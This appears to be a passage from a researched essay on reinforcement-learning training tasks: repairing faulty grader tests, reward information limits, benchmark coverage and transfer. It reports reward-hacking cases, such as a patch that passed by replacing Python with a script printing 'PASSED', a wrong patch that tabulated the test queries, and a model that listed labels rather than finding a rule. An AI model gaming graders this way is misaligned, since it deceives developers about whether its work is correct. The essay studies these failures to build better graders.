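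The interviewees said the main obstacle was keeping quality up as production grows. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to make sure they do the work themselves instead of handing it to a language model. Someone also has to test each grader against cheating over many rounds.

### Repairing faulty tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes this checking of 731 programming tasks, of which the team repaired 391 and discarded 89. The tasks form a benchmark, but training tasks have the same parts: an instruction, a copy of a software project and hidden tests.

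| Fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading program or environment is defective | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
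| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

In one task, models followed the instruction and reported the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The instruction did not mention removing ".app".

Automated audits flagged 200 tasks for the last round of repairs, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on them, or about two hours per task. Whenever they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team also moved the grading to a fresh copy of the project. The old grader ran where the model had just worked, so a program that fixed nothing could earn full marks by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

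Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, and a wrong patch still passed in 23 of them. One such patch was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The engineers had mostly fixed faults that make correct work fail. They had not written new tests for tasks with weak tests, and a weak test is hard to notice until someone tries to cheat it.

### Automatic repairs

Language models can write the missing tests for very little money, but when Rajan ran the tests that an automated loop had written for $3.60, they repaired only two of eight hackable tasks. Rajan's first audit had reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat. That count relied on a model's opinion of whether each new test blocked the wrong patch. Running the tests also showed that three of the 11 tasks had never accepted a wrong patch.

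The official fix failed 61.9% of that run's new tests, as mentioned earlier. Some of these tests imported code from the wrong place, and some checked for the opposite of the documented behavior. The loop discarded them, but many of the remaining tests passed both the official fix and the wrong patch, so they did not block the wrong patch. A software error made the results worse by causing the loop to write its tests against the wrong set of patches. An earlier run had neither that error nor the check against the official fix, and it did no better. The model judge reported seven repairs, but running the tests confirmed one.

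Rajan's current method counts a repair only if the new test, when run, passes the official fix and fails the wrong patch. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, and for all nine found in a sample of Nvidia's data. The Nvidia audit cost $2.51. The method is cheap because each task already had a correct solution to compare with, which new kinds of work often lack. Each test is also known to block only one wrong patch, so a policy could find others that pass.

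A developer can save effort by repairing the worst tasks first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that sampled 16 programs per task to predict which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the reward given to wrong code.

For scientific tasks, Rajan corrupted correct results in known ways, such as rescaling numbers or shuffling rows, and checked whether the graders rejected them. Five of 40 graders accepted a result that was clearly wrong. Attacks by a language model had missed all five, probably because a model searches for shortcuts rather than overly loose tolerances.

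### Little information from long attempts

A reliable grader still gives the policy very little information about each attempt. If a share p of attempts succeeds, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A result that is easy to predict carries less.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Bits per attempt, at most | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
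|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | Over 99% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 56% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |

These limits are the same whether an attempt takes a minute or a week. With GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts with no successes, so Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the policy solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the policy never solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without help. One interviewee would drop tasks once the policy succeeds on about 70% of attempts. Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, so it would have little left to learn from tasks of that difficulty, however carefully engineers had repaired them.

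Grading errors reduce the useful information further. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed and the grader also passes 5% of the failures. Nearly half of the passing grades then go to failures, and each grade provides on average 0.19 bits about whether the attempt succeeded, down from 0.29 with an error-free grader.

AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, compares this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token supplies up to 16 bits at the start of pre-training and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can guess most of the text. A pass-or-fail reward supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and less than 0.000001 bits per token after a software task of a million tokens. Ord notes that these figures are upper limits and that a model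 may learn less. Partial credit could also carry more than one bit, and knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of an internet comment.

Reinforcement learning has produced large gains from very few bits of reward information. The verdicts on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses contained at most two thirds of a megabyte of information about correctness, yet the model's accuracy on the AIME competition rose about fivefold. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is possible because all the information in a reward is about the task, while most of the information in pre-training is irrelevant to any particular task. On this account, a few bits can be enough if pre-training has already brought the model close to the desired behavior, but they could never teach it a language from scratch. As further evidence,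 the post says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives a signal on every token.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly argues that picking one of eight finished models conveys at most three bits, but that even one bit can separate a perfect model from a poor one.

The blog post's explanation assumes the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. If it doesn't, its few bits of information are just as concentrated on the wrong goal.

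Another response is to give the policy more information than a score. *STRIDE* (2026) observes that attempts with completely different mistakes can receive the same score of 0, and proposes written feedback on each step. This gives the evaluator more chances to make errors, and step scorers have already proved easy to game.

Ord has since made a related argument about computing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing when a model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on this and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

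### Which kinds of work have cheap checks

Mathematics problems are the easiest to produce, since a question with a known answer needs no environment. Code can come with tests. Office work in a simulated program produces something a grader can inspect, such as a spreadsheet, and Barber and Denain's interviewees expected this kind of task to grow rapidly. Lee and colleagues propose drawing forecasting questions in bulk from markets, public statistics and news, though training on new events means waiting for their outcomes. Even in programming, tests cover only part of what matters, since many programs may pass the same tests but differ in how easy they are to maintain.

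Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how unevenly benchmarks cover occupations. Mercor compared 29 public benchmarks with 923 American occupations, and counted an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks had five or more benchmark questions. By this generous standard, 208 of the 923 were covered.

| Job family | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
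| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Mercor sells this kind of data, and developers' private training tasks may be distributed differently. Some of the benchmarks may rely on rubrics, so coverage doesn't guarantee an accurate reward.

Some methods can reward answers to any question that has a written reference answer, without a program or judge to compare the two. The policy reasons about the question, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report how well one such method, RLPR, agreed with human labels on general questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, RLPR scored about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based verifier. RLPR still gives too little credit to correct answers worded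 differently from the reference, and someone has to write the reference answers.

Models seem to be strongest on tasks that are easy to check. Claude Opus 5, which solves nearly all of the repaired programming tasks, scored near chance when Baig and colleagues asked it to pick the better of two research proposals. But this comparison shows how well the model does each task, not how fast it improved, and the experts themselves disagreed about many of the proposals. The AIGI essay notes that the impressive gains from reinforcement learning came on topics that developers had chosen for extra training. Those topics also attract the most investment, so it's unclear how much of the progress is due to the checks. Progress is also hard to measure on work that nobody can grade.

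### Relying on transfer

Since developers can't build a grader for everything, they train where they can check answers and hope the skills carry over to other work. Early experiments gave this some support. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a model at the level of GPT-2 label language tasks, then trained GPT-4 on the labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. With an adjustment that gave more weight to its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. The following year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization by training evaluators only on the easier problems in the MATH benchmark. The evaluators still helped models solve the harder ones.

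Both experiments stayed within one kind of task, but a developer may need gains from training on mathematics to carry over to legal or medical advice. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other areas. But in a controlled comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics alone transferred well, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often damaged its other abilities. The choice of training method may therefore explain some of the failures.

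People who sell training tasks are less optimistic about mathematics. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Ord expects the gains from reinforcement learning to be narrow in all domains, and points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. But those systems started without the broad knowledge that a language model has. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* replies that reinforcement learning doesn't generalize far, but neither does pre-training, which only seems to because its text covers so many tasks. If that is right, developers will need graders for each important skill.

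A faulty grader for mathematics or code may also do harm well beyond those subjects, including in work where nobody can check the result. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, training a small Llama model with uncorrected verifier errors cut its accuracy on a separate set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. In another, models trained with verifiable rewards attempted logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, but the checker looked only at the labels the rule produced. One model listed the labels case by case, without finding a rule, on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

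Measuring transfer to such work takes expert judgment, but far less of it than training would. Baig and colleagues used 92 pairs of research proposals, which left each model's score uncertain by about 10 points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as many pairs, so a few hundred careful verdicts would be enough, compared with the millions needed for training.
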